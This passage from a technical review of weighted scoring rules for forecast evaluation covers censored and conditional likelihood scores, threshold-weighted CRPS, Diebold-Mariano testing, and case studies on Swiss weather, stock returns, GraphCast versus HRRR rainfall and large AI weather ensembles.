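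For forecasts of several quantities, the review of verification tools generally recommends vertical re-scaling because it takes any weight function directly and works with ensembles. The evaluator still has to choose the centre. For the energy score with general weights, Allen and colleagues could guarantee that the re-scaled version is proper, but not that it is strictly locally proper. De Punder and colleagues' method also takes the weight directly and isn't limited to kernel scores, but for scores based on distances it also needs a stand-in for outcomes outside the region.

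### Three wet days in Switzerland

Allen and colleagues tried these scores on rainfall forecasts from MeteoSwiss, the Swiss weather service, for 245 stations in and around Switzerland. The raw forecasts were ensembles of 21 members covering the next three days. They corrected each day's forecast statistically, using data from the autumns of 2016 and 2017, and tested the corrected forecasts on the autumns of 2018 and 2019.

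They then joined the corrected days into three-day scenarios in several ways. One version treats the days as independent, given the ensemble. Another links them as strongly as possible, so that the wettest first day goes with the wettest second and third days. These versions give the same forecast for each day and differ only in how they combine the days. The table gives average energy scores, with standard errors in brackets.

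| Weighting | Raw ensemble | Independent days | Linked days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.33 (0.03) | 3.27 (0.03) | 3.35 (0.03) |
| At least 25 mm on each day, localizing | 0.102 (0.011) | 0.114 (0.012) | 0.107 (0.010) |
| At least 25 mm on each day, not localizing | 0.733 (0.018) | 0.681 (0.017) | 0.686 (0.018) |
| At least 75 mm in total, localizing | 0.674 (0.028) | 0.601 (0.027) | 0.602 (0.026) |

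The independent version beats the raw ensemble overall, but the raw ensemble does better under the localizing score for three wet days in a row. Allen and colleagues take this as a sign that the best strategy overall may not be the best for high-impact events. The gap of 0.012 is only about one standard error of either average, so it is weak evidence. All the forecasts were scored on the same weather, so the difference between them may be more certain than the separate errors suggest, but the table doesn't include enough information to check this.

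The choice of transformation alone changes the ranking. The version that isn't localizing raises each day's rainfall to at least 25 mm, so a single wet day is enough to affect the score. Single wet days are far more common than three in a row, and the statistical correction had improved the single-day forecasts. The same improvement probably explains the results for total rainfall, since one very wet day can also bring the total to 75 mm.

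The raw ensemble ranks first under the unweighted variogram score, which is based on how the days vary together. In *Proper Scoring Rules for Multivariate Probabilistic Forecasts based on Aggregation and Transformation*, Pic, Dombry and colleagues (2024) note that propriety alone doesn't make a score informative, and advise comparing forecasts under several scores.

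## Whether weighting helps to tell forecasters apart

In the Swiss rainfall study, the raw ensemble scored better than the independent version by about one standard error on three wet days in a row, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Such small differences are common with weighted scores because few outcomes fall in the region of interest. Evaluators usually judge them with a test that Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995. Statisticians disagree about whether weighting the score helps this test identify the better forecaster.

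### The Diebold-Mariano test

Suppose an evaluator scores forecasters F and G on n days. The *Diebold-Mariano test* starts by subtracting G's score from F's on each day. The evaluator then averages these differences to get d̄, estimates their standard deviation σ̂, and computes

T = √n · d̄ / σ̂.

If both forecasters have the same expected score, T roughly follows a standard normal distribution when n is large. It then lies between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time, so a value outside that range is evidence that the expected scores differ. For example, if F's average score over 400 days is 0.05 lower than G's and the daily differences have a standard deviation of 0.4, T is 20 × (−0.05)/0.4 = −2.5. Lower scores are better, so the test favours F.

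When forecasts are made several days ahead, the variance needs a correction, because one unexpected storm can spoil several overlapping forecasts and make neighbouring score differences similar. An ideal forecaster's errors at a lead time of k days are unrelated if they are at least k days apart. Gneiting and Ranjan therefore add to the variance twice the sum of the covariances between score differences 1 to k − 1 days apart. Diks and colleagues use a different variance estimate, which according to Lerch and colleagues tends to give values of T closer to zero, particularly in large samples.

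The test's null hypothesis is only that the two forecasts have equal expected scores, not that either forecast is correct. Whether it holds depends on the score, because two forecasts can have the same expected CRPS but different expected twCRPS. Changing the score therefore changes the null hypothesis as well as the test's *power*, the probability that it detects a real difference.

### Why the plain logarithmic score is hard to beat

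Suppose one of two forecasts is exactly right and the evaluator wants to know which. In 1933, Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that the most powerful test compares the likelihoods of the data under the two forecasts. It rejects the density f₀ in favour of f₁ if

∑ log f₁(y_t) − ∑ log f₀(y_t) > log k,

where the evaluator chooses k so that the test wrongly rejects f₀ with a fixed probability, such as 5%. No other test with the same rate of false rejections has more power.

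The left side is the difference between the forecasters' total logarithmic scores. As Lerch and colleagues point out, a one-sided Diebold-Mariano test with the unweighted logarithmic score compares the same sum with a cut-off of 1.64 √n σ̂. It differs from the optimal test only in that its cut-off must be estimated from the data, so a weighted score can do little better. The argument still holds if a forecast is slightly wrong, since this reduces the likelihood test's power only slightly.

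In earlier simulations, Diks and colleagues compared a standard normal distribution with a fat-tailed Student t. As they moved the threshold further into the left tail, they enlarged the sample to keep five expected outcomes below it, which takes about 32 outcomes for a threshold of −1 and about 800 for −2.5. Their weighted tests became more powerful as the threshold moved, which seemed to show that weighting helps, but the larger samples could also explain the increase.

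Lerch and colleagues gave the unweighted scores the same larger samples. In one-sided tests at extreme thresholds, the unweighted logarithmic score had much more power than any of the weighted scores. For thresholds between 0 and 1, the power of the twCRPS and the conditional likelihood score seemed to exceed the theoretical maximum, but only because tests based on them rejected the true distribution in more than 5% of samples.

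The Neyman-Pearson result does not apply directly when both forecasts are wrong, so Lerch and colleagues tested that case too. They used a normal distribution, a distribution with the same left half but a heavy right tail, and an equal mixture of the two. They generated the data from one of the first two distributions and compared the mixture with the other as forecasts. Because half of the mixture is the true distribution, its expected score is at least as good as the other forecast's under any proper score.

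With 100 outcomes per sample, weighting gave mixed results. When the data were normal, tests with the twCRPS and the censored likelihood score favored the mixture more often as the threshold rose. When the data had the heavy tail, the tests favored the mixture less often as the threshold rose, and at high thresholds they increasingly favored the normal distribution.

In the study of US growth and inflation, weighting also seemed to weaken the evidence that AR-TVP-SV forecasts better than the simpler AR model. Under the unweighted CRPS and logarithmic score, the p-values for its lead were between 0.00 and 0.06, apart from one of 0.37. (A p-value is the probability of a lead at least as large as the one observed, in either direction, if the two models' expected scores are equal.) The p-values under the twCRPS were generally larger, although the rankings were similar.

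### If nothing exceeds the threshold, the lighter tail wins

The wrong choices in the heavy-tailed simulation arise because the threshold can lie above the largest outcome in the sample. The twCRPS and the censored likelihood score then depend only on how much probability each forecast gave to the tail. The forecast that gave the tail less probability scores better, even if the true tail is heavy.

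In that simulation, the probability of exceeding a threshold of 5 is 0.37% under the true distribution, 0.19% under the mixture, and about 0.00003% under the normal distribution. In about 69% of samples, none of the 100 outcomes exceeds 5. In those samples, the mixture's censored likelihood penalty is 0.0019 a day and the normal distribution's is practically zero, so the normal distribution scores better by 0.19 points in total, even though it is the worse forecast.

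The score is still proper, because the normal distribution is penalized at least 6.8 points more than the mixture when an outcome exceeds 5. The mixture therefore scores better on average over many samples, although it scores worse in most of them.

A significance test makes it even harder for the mixture to win. Suppose that m of the n outcomes exceed the threshold, that the score difference is D on each of those days, and that it is close to zero on the rest. The average difference is mD/n and the standard deviation is about D√(m/n), so

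T ≈ √n · (mD/n) / (D√(m/n)) = √m.

The size of the score difference, D, cancels out of the test statistic T. A single outcome above the threshold therefore gives a T of about 1, however badly one forecaster did that day. It takes at least four such outcomes for T to exceed 1.96, the critical value at the 5% level, and more if the differences vary in size.

If no outcome exceeds the threshold, however, the difference in scores is the same every day. The estimated standard deviation is zero, and the formula gives an infinite T in favour of the lighter tail. An evaluator who sets the threshold above every outcome in the test period will therefore favour the forecaster who gave less probability to exceeding it. Unweighted scores have no threshold, so they avoid this particular problem.

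### A different question

Holzmann and Klar accept the Neyman-Pearson argument but do not think it bears on the purpose of weighting, which in their view is to disregard errors outside the region of interest.

The simulations by Lerch and colleagues could not show this benefit, because all their forecasts were identical and correct in the left half, so there were no errors outside the region to disregard. The example of Diks and colleagues has a similar limitation, since the normal and Student t distributions are both symmetric and differ equally in the two tails.

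Disregarding the rest of the distribution changes the hypotheses. Let A be the region of interest, p the true density, and p₀ and p₁ the two forecasts. Neyman and Pearson compare p = p₀ with p = p₁ everywhere. Holzmann and Klar compare

p = p₀ on A with p = p₁ on A.

Each hypothesis is now *composite*, meaning that it covers many distributions. If A contains the returns below −1%, the first hypothesis fixes the density there, and therefore the total probability of a return above −1%, but not the shape of the density above −1%.

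With an unweighted score, the distribution of the total score difference depends on that unspecified shape, so an evaluator would need a cut-off that is safe for every possible shape. Computing one is usually infeasible. A localizing score treats all outcomes outside A the same, so a single cut-off works for every distribution covered by the first hypothesis.

### The optimal test for a region

In *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing*, Holzmann and Klar prove two results about these hypotheses for independent outcomes. Their Theorem 4 is about tests that add up the differences in a localizing score and reject the first hypothesis if the sum is too large. Each such test has the same probability of rejection for every distribution covered by a given hypothesis. Among these tests, the one that uses the censored likelihood score has the most power.

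Theorem 5 extends the comparison to all tests with the same limit on false rejections, including tests that use the exact values outside A. The power of such a test can depend on the true shape outside A, so the theorem compares the lowest power each test can have. No test has a higher minimum power than the test based on the censored likelihood score. For a single observation, this test is also the most powerful one, whatever the shape outside A. Holzmann and Klar could not settle whether this holds for several observations.

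Their proofs censor every outcome outside A. Each hypothesis then describes just one distribution, and the Neyman-Pearson result applies again. The logarithm of the likelihood ratio is

∑ log( p₁(y)/p₀(y) ) + m log( (1 − P₁(A)) / (1 − P₀(A)) ),

where the sum runs over the outcomes in A and m is the number of outcomes outside it. This is the difference between the two total censored likelihood scores.

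De Punder and colleagues settle the open case with a generalized Neyman-Pearson lemma. For any number of observations, the censored likelihood ratio gives the *uniformly most powerful* test, meaning no test with the same limit on false rejections has more power against any distribution covered by the second hypothesis. The forecasts and the region may change from day to day, as long as they depend only on earlier information.

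The values outside A do not help. For any distribution that matches p₁ on A, the first hypothesis includes a distribution with the same shape outside A, so a test must also limit false rejections under that one. The shared shape cancels in the likelihood ratio of the two, which leaves the censored ratio. By the Neyman-Pearson result, no test can distinguish this pair better than one based on the censored ratio, and that ratio is the same for every shape outside A.

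The conditional likelihood score does not have this property. De Punder and colleagues prove this with two forecasts that have the same shape on A but give it different probabilities, like those of the sober and the alarmist wind forecaster. The sober forecast gives a 1% chance of wind above 20 m/s, and the alarmist forecast gives 20%. Suppose an evaluator sees one day and allows a 5% chance of rejecting the sober forecast when it is correct. The optimal test always rejects it if the wind exceeds 20 m/s, and rejects it at random on 4% of other days. If the alarmist forecast is correct, this test has a power of 23%. The conditional likelihood ratio is 1 whatever the wind speed, so a test based on it can only reject at random and has a power of 5%.

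These theorems assume that one of the two forecasts is exactly right on the region of interest. In most applications both are somewhat wrong, and the evaluator wants to know which is less wrong. De Punder and colleagues note that there is generally no uniformly most powerful test in that case, so scores such as the CRPS may still be useful.

### Four simulated comparisons

Holzmann and Klar tested their argument with simulated data from a standard normal distribution. They drew 10,000 samples of 100 outcomes for each scenario and applied a two-sided Diebold-Mariano test at the 5% level. The weight was 1 for values at or above a threshold r and 0 for values below it.

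| Scenario | Forecast 1 | Forecast 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Heavy left tail, normal right half | Normal left half, heavy right tail |
| B | Smoothed version of A's forecast 1 | Smoothed version of A's forecast 2 |
| C | Standard normal | Heavy left tail, normal right half |
| D | Standard normal | Smoothed version of C's forecast 2 |

In Scenario A, the two forecasts are mirror images, so they are equally wrong overall. With the plain logarithmic score, a 5% test favours forecast 1 in about 2.5% of samples and forecast 2 in another 2.5%, as it should when the expected scores are equal. But someone who cares only about positive outcomes should prefer forecast 1, which is exactly right for those outcomes. With the censored likelihood score, the test favours forecast 1 more often as r rises above −2.5, and does so in about 60% of samples once r is above −0.5.

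The conditional likelihood score and the penalized weighted likelihood gained power at even lower thresholds. Almost no outcomes lie below such thresholds, so Holzmann and Klar treat this gain as an artefact. The CRPS-based scores generally had less power than the likelihood scores.

At high thresholds, tests with the conditional likelihood score and the conditional CRPS lost all their power. Only outcomes above the threshold affect these scores, and with a threshold of 2, fewer than four of the 100 outcomes exceed it in about four out of five samples. By the calculation above, the test cannot reject in those samples. In a version of Scenario B in Holzmann and Klar's earlier paper, the sample size grew with the threshold to keep the expected number of outcomes above it at ten, and the power of the tests eventually rose for all the weighted scores.

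No real forecast is exactly right on half the real line, so both forecasts in Scenario B are wrong everywhere, though forecast 1 is close to the truth for large positive outcomes. The results resemble those of Scenario A.

Scenario C supports Lerch and colleagues. Forecast 1 is exactly right, and forecast 2 is wrong only below zero. The plain logarithmic score detects this error much more often than the plain CRPS does. The weighted scores match their unweighted versions when r is very low, but lose power as r rises and the region excludes more of the outcomes below zero. Once r reaches zero, they cannot tell the forecasts apart, because the two are identical above that point.

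In Scenario C, tests using any of the likelihood-based weighted scores favored the wrong forecast unusually often when the threshold was just below zero, while tests using the CRPS-based scores did not. When Holzmann and Klar smoothed the wrong forecast in Scenario D, the peak rate of false rejections was no longer much higher for the likelihood-based scores than for the CRPS-based ones. They conclude that the censored likelihood score is the best choice for a Diebold-Mariano test.

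All four scenarios use normal data, and in scenario A the wrong forecast has the heavier right tail. The light-tail effect therefore helps the correct forecast at high thresholds. This probably makes the censored likelihood score look better than it should at r = 2, but it can't explain the result near r = 0, where about half of the outcomes lie in the region.

### Losses and gains on the stock market

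Holzmann and Klar then compared three models of daily returns on the S&P 500 index and Deutsche Bank shares from 2009 to 2016. All three are *GARCH* models, in which tomorrow's variance depends on today's variance and on how far today's return was from its mean:

σ²_t = ω + α(x_{t−1} − μ)² + βσ²_{t−1}.

The three models differ only in the distribution of the shocks, which is normal, Student t, or skewed t. Holzmann and Klar fitted each model to the previous 500 days and forecast the next day, which gave 1,513 forecasts for the index and 1,533 for Deutsche Bank. Diagnostic plots for the bank suggested that all three models were slightly wrong.

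For Deutsche Bank, the unweighted scores show no clear difference between the t and the skewed t. The test statistic is −0.61 for the logarithmic score and −0.70 for the CRPS, where positive values favour the skewed t. The weighted scores separate losses from gains:

| Region | Share of days | Censored likelihood | Penalized weighted likelihood | twCRPS | Complemented CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
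| Below −3% | 9.6% | 1.65 | 1.66 | 0.25 | 0.53 |
| Below −1% | 30% | 2.30 | 2.20 | 1.22 | 1.45 |
| Below 0 | 50% | 1.31 | 1.60 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Above 0 | 50% | −2.10 | −2.03 | −1.88 | −1.79 |
| Above 1% | 32% | −1.49 | −1.46 | −1.49 | −0.96 |
| Above 3% | 9.2% | −1.76 | −1.72 | −1.11 | −0.91 |

Every statistic favours the skewed t for losses and the plain t for gains. As in Scenario A, these opposite differences cancel in the overall score. Holzmann and Klar conclude that the skewed t is the method of choice for risk management.

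The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. No CRPS-based statistic in this comparison exceeds 1.96. Four likelihood statistics do, but they amount to two results because the two likelihood scores are nearly the same for each region. The study reports 132 test statistics across both markets, and about seven would exceed 1.96 by chance if all the models had equal expected scores. Many of the tests overlap, so the number of chance findings could easily be higher or lower. The strongest result, a statistic of 2.30, has a p-value of about 0.02, which rises to 0.13 when multiplied by six to allow for the six regions.

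The result is also weaker for returns below −3%, which Holzmann and Klar consider the ones that matter for risk management. The censored likelihood statistic there is only 1.65, with almost 150 days in the region. In their earlier paper, they suggest that the contrast may come from the centre of the distribution, where the skewed t seemed to fit better just below zero and the plain t just above. A better fit near zero would help a bank less than a better forecast of large losses.

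In another of the study's comparisons, between the t and normal distributions for Deutsche Bank, weighting weakens the evidence, as Lerch and colleagues would expect. The plain logarithmic score gives 2.43 in favour of the t, and no weighted score gives more than 1.99.

For the S&P 500, the two scores differ on where the t distribution improves on the normal. The censored likelihood score gives 2.72 for returns below zero and 0.51 for those above, so the improvement seems to lie in the losses. The twCRPS gives 0.02 for losses and 2.52 for gains, which places the improvement in the gains. Two proper scores can differ in this way when both models are imperfect.

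### Censoring compared with conditioning

De Punder and colleagues ran simulations with more outcomes in the region of interest. When they compared a normal with a Student t distribution in the left tail, they chose the sample size so that 20 outcomes were expected below the threshold. For a threshold of −2.5 and normal data, this required about 3,200 outcomes in total. The censored scores then rarely favored the wrong forecast, even when the data came from the heavy-tailed t. A sample with no outcomes below the threshold is extremely unlikely at that size, so the light-tail effect has little chance to appear. The censored likelihood score generally had the most power of the scores they tried.

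Another of their simulations resembles the contest between the sober and the alarmist forecaster. It uses two Laplace distributions, which have exponential tails on both sides. The first is centred at −1 with a scale of 1, and the second at 1 with a scale of 1.1. Their shapes are almost the same below −1, but for any threshold between −3 and −1, the probability of falling below it is five to six times as high under the first.

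Conditional scores had little power at thresholds below −1 and selected the wrong forecast in up to 10% of samples. Censored scores were far more powerful and hardly ever selected the wrong one. Adding a binary score to the conditional scores, as Holzmann and Klar propose, raised their power to the level of the censored likelihood score, and most of that power probably came from the binary score.

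De Punder and colleagues also compared the scores on real data, with six forecasting methods in each application. They used the *model confidence set*, a procedure that runs Diebold-Mariano tests on all pairs of methods and drops methods one at a time until the tests no longer detect differences among the rest, so a score that separates the methods well leaves a small set.

The first application covers S&P 500 returns from 1996 to 2022, with thresholds between the 1% and 25% quantiles. The second covers forecasts of US inflation for the 180 months up to December 2015, both near the 2% target and far from it. The third covers Dutch daily temperatures from 2003 to 2023, with a focus on hot days or on days near 18 °C, about the best temperature for growing potato tubers. In the table, "smaller" is the share of comparisons in which censoring left strictly fewer methods, and "ratio" is the average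 size of the other set relative to the censored one.

| Application and horizon | Conditional score: smaller | Ratio | Conditional plus logarithmic binary score: smaller | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500, lower tail, 1 day | 75% | 2.38 | 38% | 1.20 |
| Inflation near 2%, 6 months | 92% | 2.67 | 67% | 1.69 |
| Inflation far from 2%, 6 months | 92% | 2.04 | 33% | 1.19 |
| Temperature, hot days, 1 day | 58% | 1.92 | 33% | 1.29 |
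| Temperature near 18 °C, 1 day | 58% | 2.21 | 42% | 1.42 |
| Average of all applications | 56% | 1.82 | 27% | 1.18 |

The average also includes longer horizons and joint forecasts for two funds that hold energy and financial shares. Censoring's advantage often shrank at longer horizons. For S&P 500 returns five days ahead, the ratio to the conditional sets was 1.29 instead of 2.38.

Censoring separates the methods clearly better than conditioning alone, which left a smaller set of methods in only 15% of comparisons. It does only modestly better than Holzmann and Klar's sum. With a logarithmic binary score, censoring left a smaller set than the sum in 27% of comparisons and a larger one in 21%. They tied in the remaining 52%, and about half of those ties were inevitable because the sum and the censored score are the same for the logarithmic score.

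A small set may also be wrong. Nobody knows which method is best on real data, so a score could produce a small set by discarding good methods. This seems less likely for censored scores, since they rarely rejected the better forecast in the simulations.

Neither the simulations nor the applications include unweighted scores, so they do not show whether a weighted test finds the better forecast more often than an unweighted one. They show only how to weight a score if the evaluator has decided to do so.

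### When to weight the score

Lerch and colleagues are right if the evaluator is looking for the true distribution and it may be among the candidates. Outcomes outside the region then help to identify the true model, and a weighted score discards them. The same can hold for imperfect models if one fault causes their errors both inside and outside the region. For example, a model with the wrong variance will be wrong in both the centre and the tails, and the evaluator will detect the error sooner on ordinary days.

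Holzmann and Klar are right that weighting helps if the candidates are wrong in different regions and only one of those regions matters. An unweighted score may then show no difference, as in Scenario A, or reliably rank first the model that is worse in the region that matters. More data would only make that wrong ranking more certain. This situation is the more common one because most real models are imperfect. For a tail, the censored likelihood score is the best-supported choice if the forecasts have densities.

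Both arguments hold only if enough outcomes fall in the region of interest. A conditional score cannot produce a significant result with fewer than about four such outcomes, and with none, the twCRPS and the censored likelihood score give the better score to the forecast with the lighter tail. An evaluator should therefore choose the score and the threshold before seeing the results, and report how many outcomes exceeded the threshold. If only a few did, a lower threshold with several dozen outcomes above it will usually give a more reliable comparison, provided that the forecasts' errors just above the lower threshold resemble their errors at more extreme values.

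## Weighted scores in weather forecasting and model training

A weather service that grades its forecasts of extremes with the twCRPS has to choose a weight function, and that choice can change which forecast scores best.

### Choosing the weight

A sharp threshold suits a decision with a fixed limit, such as stopping a crane when the wind reaches 16 m/s. A smooth weight makes more sense if damage builds up gradually or the right limit is uncertain. In their review of verification tools, Allen and colleagues list several weights based on the normal curve. The distribution function Φ emphasises high values, 1 − Φ low values, and the density φ values near the centre.

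With a mean of μ = 16 m/s and a standard deviation of σ = 2 m/s, the weight for high values is 0.16 at 14 m/s, 0.5 at 16 m/s and 0.84 at 18 m/s. The matching chaining function, whose slope is the weight, is

v(z) = (z − μ) Φ((z − μ)/σ) + σ φ((z − μ)/σ).

Under this function, the distance from 14 to 16 m/s counts as 0.63 m/s and the distance from 16 to 18 m/s as 1.37 m/s. With a sharp threshold at 16 m/s, these distances would count as 0 and 2 m/s.

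The next choice is whether to use the same threshold everywhere or set it locally. MeteoSwiss bases its heat warnings on daily mean temperatures of 25 °C and 27 °C throughout Switzerland, assuming that heat is about equally dangerous across the country. In *Huge Ensembles Part I*, Mahesh, Collins and colleagues (2024) instead used the 95th percentile of past temperatures at each point on a global grid. They calculated it for each month at four times of day, giving 48 thresholds per point, so a mild January night can count as extreme. They justify including such cases by noting that warm nights affect fires and human health, and warm winters affect farming.

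A threshold can also remove meaningless differences. *How Wet-Biased Datasets Shape the Training and Mislead the Evaluation* (2026), a paper on short-range rain forecasts, scores radar images measured in dBZ, a logarithmic unit of echo strength. It reports that dry pixels can have values as low as −32.5 dBZ, and that differences among such low values dominate the ordinary CRPS. A twCRPS with a threshold of 10 dBZ treats these low values as equal.

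An evaluator who can't settle on one threshold can plot the score against many. The plot shows where one forecast starts to score better than another, but it also makes it easier to pick a threshold that favours a preferred model. This is another reason to fix the main threshold in advance.

### Software and small ensembles

The R package scoringRules and the Python package scoringrules both calculate threshold-weighted, conditional and vertically re-scaled scores for ensembles. Another Python package, scores, gained the twCRPS through the work behind *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts*, by Nicholas Loveday of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology and Tracy Hertneky of the US National Center for Atmospheric Research. The package also includes a Diebold-Mariano test that allows for correlation between neighbouring days.

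In *Improving Probabilistic Forecasts of Extreme Wind Speeds by Training Statistical Post-Processing Models*, Wessel, Ferro and colleagues (2025) collect and derive exact twCRPS formulas for ten families of distributions, from the normal to the generalized Pareto. Users of these families therefore don't need to draw samples to compute the score.

Users scoring an ensemble also have to decide whether to correct for its size. Like the plain CRPS, the plain twCRPS understates the spread because it pairs each member with itself. If the M members are independent draws from a distribution, this raises the expected score by ½E|v(X) − v(X′)|/M above the score of the distribution itself. The fair version removes this bias.

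With a threshold of 16 m/s, the earlier ensemble of 11, 14, 17, 19 and 24 m/s had a twCRPS of 1.68 when the wind peaked at 20 m/s and 0.88 when it peaked at 13 m/s. The fair scores were 1.30 and 0.50.

The fair version does not penalize a false alarm from a single ensemble member, however extreme, which matters for rare events. Suppose the outcome is below the threshold and one member lies above it by a distance d. The false alarm adds d/M to the average distance from the outcome, and the term for the ensemble's spread subtracts exactly d/M. The score is still correct on average over many draws from the underlying distribution, since two or more false alarms in the same ensemble do incur a penalty. But if users will treat the ensemble itself as the forecast, the plain version is the better choice, and Loveday and Hertneky chose it for that reason.

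### Heavy rain from an AI model and a physical model

Loveday and Hertneky compared two models that forecast six-hour rainfall in the United States. GraphCast is an AI model with grid points about 25 km apart, and the High-Resolution Rapid Refresh (HRRR) is a physical model with a 3 km grid. Loveday and Hertneky scored 973 daily runs of each model, from January 2022 to August 2024, against rain gauge measurements at weather stations. The threshold was each station's 99th percentile, estimated from past weather data. Rainfall exceeds this threshold in about 15 six-hour periods a year.

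A fine grid can be a disadvantage in such a comparison. Suppose the threshold is 30 mm, and a storm drops 50 mm of rain on station A and misses station B, but a fine-grid model puts the storm over B. Counting only rain above the threshold, the model's forecast is 20 mm too low at A and 20 mm too high at B, for a total penalty of 40. A model that forecast no heavy rain anywhere would have a penalty of 20. Meteorologists call this the *double penalty*.

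Loveday and Hertneky therefore treated all the grid points around a station as an ensemble. If the neighbourhood in the example covers both stations, the detailed model gives each a 50% chance of 50 mm. Its twCRPS is then 5 at each station, or 10 in total, while the other model's penalty is still 20.

They matched the neighbourhoods by area, so that one GraphCast point corresponds to 63 HRRR points.

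| Comparison | CRPS | twCRPS above the 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| One grid point from each model | HRRR better for the first 24 hours, then mixed | GraphCast better at all lead times |
| Neighbourhoods of similar area | HRRR better at all lead times | HRRR better at short lead times only |

GraphCast forecast heavy rain far less often than it occurred, while HRRR's forecast frequencies closely matched the observations. This difference may partly explain GraphCast's success in the point-by-point comparison. Under the twCRPS, the best single-number forecast is the median, which stays below the threshold unless the chance of heavy rain exceeds 50%, so a model that rarely forecasts heavy rain has an advantage.

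With the threshold at the 99.9th percentile, HRRR was significantly better in only one case, at six hours with the largest neighbourhood. A fixed threshold of 50 mm gave similar results. An evaluator who picked the threshold and neighbourhood afterwards could therefore have concluded that either model was better.

Loveday and Hertneky also asked how the models would compare if forecasters knew each model's biases. They adjusted the forecasts with the best-fitting rule that never reversed their order from driest to wettest. HRRR was still better six hours ahead. From 24 hours onwards, GraphCast had the lower twCRPS for the largest neighbourhood, but the difference was not significant.

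Two other papers develop this idea for models that forecast single values. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) proposes converting each model's forecasts into predictive distributions using past outcomes, then applying the twCRPS. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) uses the same score and explains that the mean squared error implicitly favours AI models trained to minimise it.

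The conversion removes that advantage, but it also hides errors in the forecast amounts. The method uses only the order of a model's forecasts, so a model that doubled every rainfall total would score as well as one that forecast the totals correctly. A weather service can therefore use the score to help decide which model to build on, but not which raw forecast to publish.

Weighting can also reveal a difference that an ordinary score misses. Loveday and Hertneky cite a 2024 study of Australian temperature forecasts in which the mean squared error showed no significant difference between meteorologists and automated guidance. A threshold-weighted version showed that the meteorologists were better at forecasting extremes.

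### An ensemble with 7,424 members

AI weather models take so little compute that they can be run thousands of times. Mahesh and colleagues trained 29 copies of a neural network on past weather and started each from two slightly different initial states, which gave 58 members. They compared this ensemble with ECMWF's 50-member physical ensemble on forecasts from every day of summer 2023.

The AI ensemble had a slightly better twCRPS than ECMWF's ensemble for extreme heat. On the ordinary CRPS, its forecasts for most variables were about as good as ECMWF forecasts issued 12 to 18 hours earlier. Together, these results don't show that the AI ensemble is especially good at extremes, because the CRPS results come from 2020 and the twCRPS results come from summer 2023. Mahesh and colleagues also scored each system against a different record of the actual weather.

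The sequel, *Huge Ensembles Part II* (2024), increases the AI ensemble to 7,424 members. Both the CRPS and the twCRPS improved by less than about 5%, even though a large ensemble contains many more extreme members.

This is largely because 58 members already describe the whole distribution well. For a perfect forecast, the plain CRPS or twCRPS of an M-member ensemble is on average 1 + 1/M times that of an infinite ensemble. With 58 members, the excess is only 1.7%, and the fair version of the score would remove it.

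The conditional CRPS has more room to improve because it uses only the members above the threshold. In a case study of Shreveport, Louisiana, 10 of the smaller ensemble's 58 members exceeded the threshold, compared with 1,340 of the larger ensemble's 7,424. By the same formula, the excess falls from 10% to less than 0.1%. In that case, the larger ensemble had a much better conditional CRPS but only a slightly better twCRPS.

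The twCRPS gives an ensemble little credit for having a few members that predict an extreme event. During a heatwave in Kansas City on 23 August 2023, the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, reached 43 °C. Ten days earlier, no member of ECMWF's ensemble had matched both the temperature and the humidity, but some of the 7,424 AI members had. Those members would be valuable for studying how such an event could develop, yet raising the forecast probability from zero to one in a thousand lowers the squared error in the twCRPS only from 1 to 0.998 when the event happens.

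### Extreme heat in Switzerland

Allen and colleagues evaluated forecasts of daily mean temperature at 149 Swiss stations for May to September from 2014 to 2020, with about 150,000 cases for each lead time. They compared MeteoSwiss's 21-member ensemble with a statistically corrected version and with a "climatological" forecast, a normal distribution fitted to each station's previous 45 days.

The correction improved the ordinary CRPS by about 15%, and its advantage grew with the twCRPS threshold. In this study, it helped forecasts of extremes more than forecasts of ordinary days, although some researchers had suspected that statistical correction would harm forecasts of extremes by pulling them towards the average.

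At the highest thresholds, however, the climatological forecast came first. The same thing happened when Allen and colleagues scored forecasts for three days together, using a threshold-weighted energy score for each of MeteoSwiss's warning levels:

| Daily mean temperatures over three days | Share of cases | Climatological | Raw ensemble | Corrected ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C or more on one or two days | 2.40% | 0.092 | 0.087 | 0.071 |
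| 25 °C or more on all three, but not always 27 °C | 0.45% | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.010 |
| 27 °C or more on all three | 0.04% | 0.0007 | 0.0041 | 0.0011 |

The raw ensemble predicted very high temperatures too often, so its poor score in the last row reflects a real fault. The climatological forecast's first place is less meaningful. The row contains only about 60 cases, and a single heatwave usually affects many stations at once, so there are far fewer separate events. With so few events, a forecast that hardly ever assigns any probability to extreme heat receives almost no penalty, even though it would be useless for issuing warnings.

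Allen and colleagues also used a conditional CRPS combined with a Brier score, but the formula they print adds the Brier score only on days below the threshold. If the true exceedance probability is β and the forecast probability is α, the expected Brier part is then (1 − β)α², which is lowest at α = 0. The printed score is therefore improper, because it rewards forecasting zero risk. Holzmann and Klar avoid this by adding the Brier score on every day. The twCRPS results don't depend on this formula.

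### Training a model on a weighted score

A scoring rule can also serve as a *loss function*, the quantity that a computer minimises when it fits a model to past data. If the model can represent the true distribution, minimising any strictly proper score will recover that distribution, given enough data. Real models are too simple to represent it, so the choice of score determines where they will be most accurate.

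Multiplying the loss by a weight that depends on the outcome leads a model, like a human forecaster, to overstate the probability of heavily weighted outcomes. Wessel and colleagues tested this on wind forecasts for 124 stations in the United Kingdom, multiplying the CRPS by a weight that rises with the observed wind speed and reaches 1 at the 90th percentile. On test days with wind above that percentile, the model trained this way had a 26% better CRPS than a model trained on the ordinary CRPS. But over all days, its Brier score for whether the wind would exceed the percentile was 18% worse, because it predicted strong winds far too often.

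Developers still use such weights, and mild ones can help. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) describes HRRRCast, an AI model for regional weather. Its training loss gives extra weight to radar echoes above 20 dBZ. Tripling the weight generally gave the best forecasts of strong echoes. Stronger weighting could still improve results at high thresholds, but could also make the distribution of forecast values less realistic.

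The twCRPS avoids the reward for exaggeration. Wessel and colleagues used it to train a standard method for correcting ensembles, *ensemble model output statistics* (EMOS). In one version, the forecast is a normal distribution cut off at zero, with

μ = a + bm + seasonal terms
log σ = c + ds + seasonal terms,

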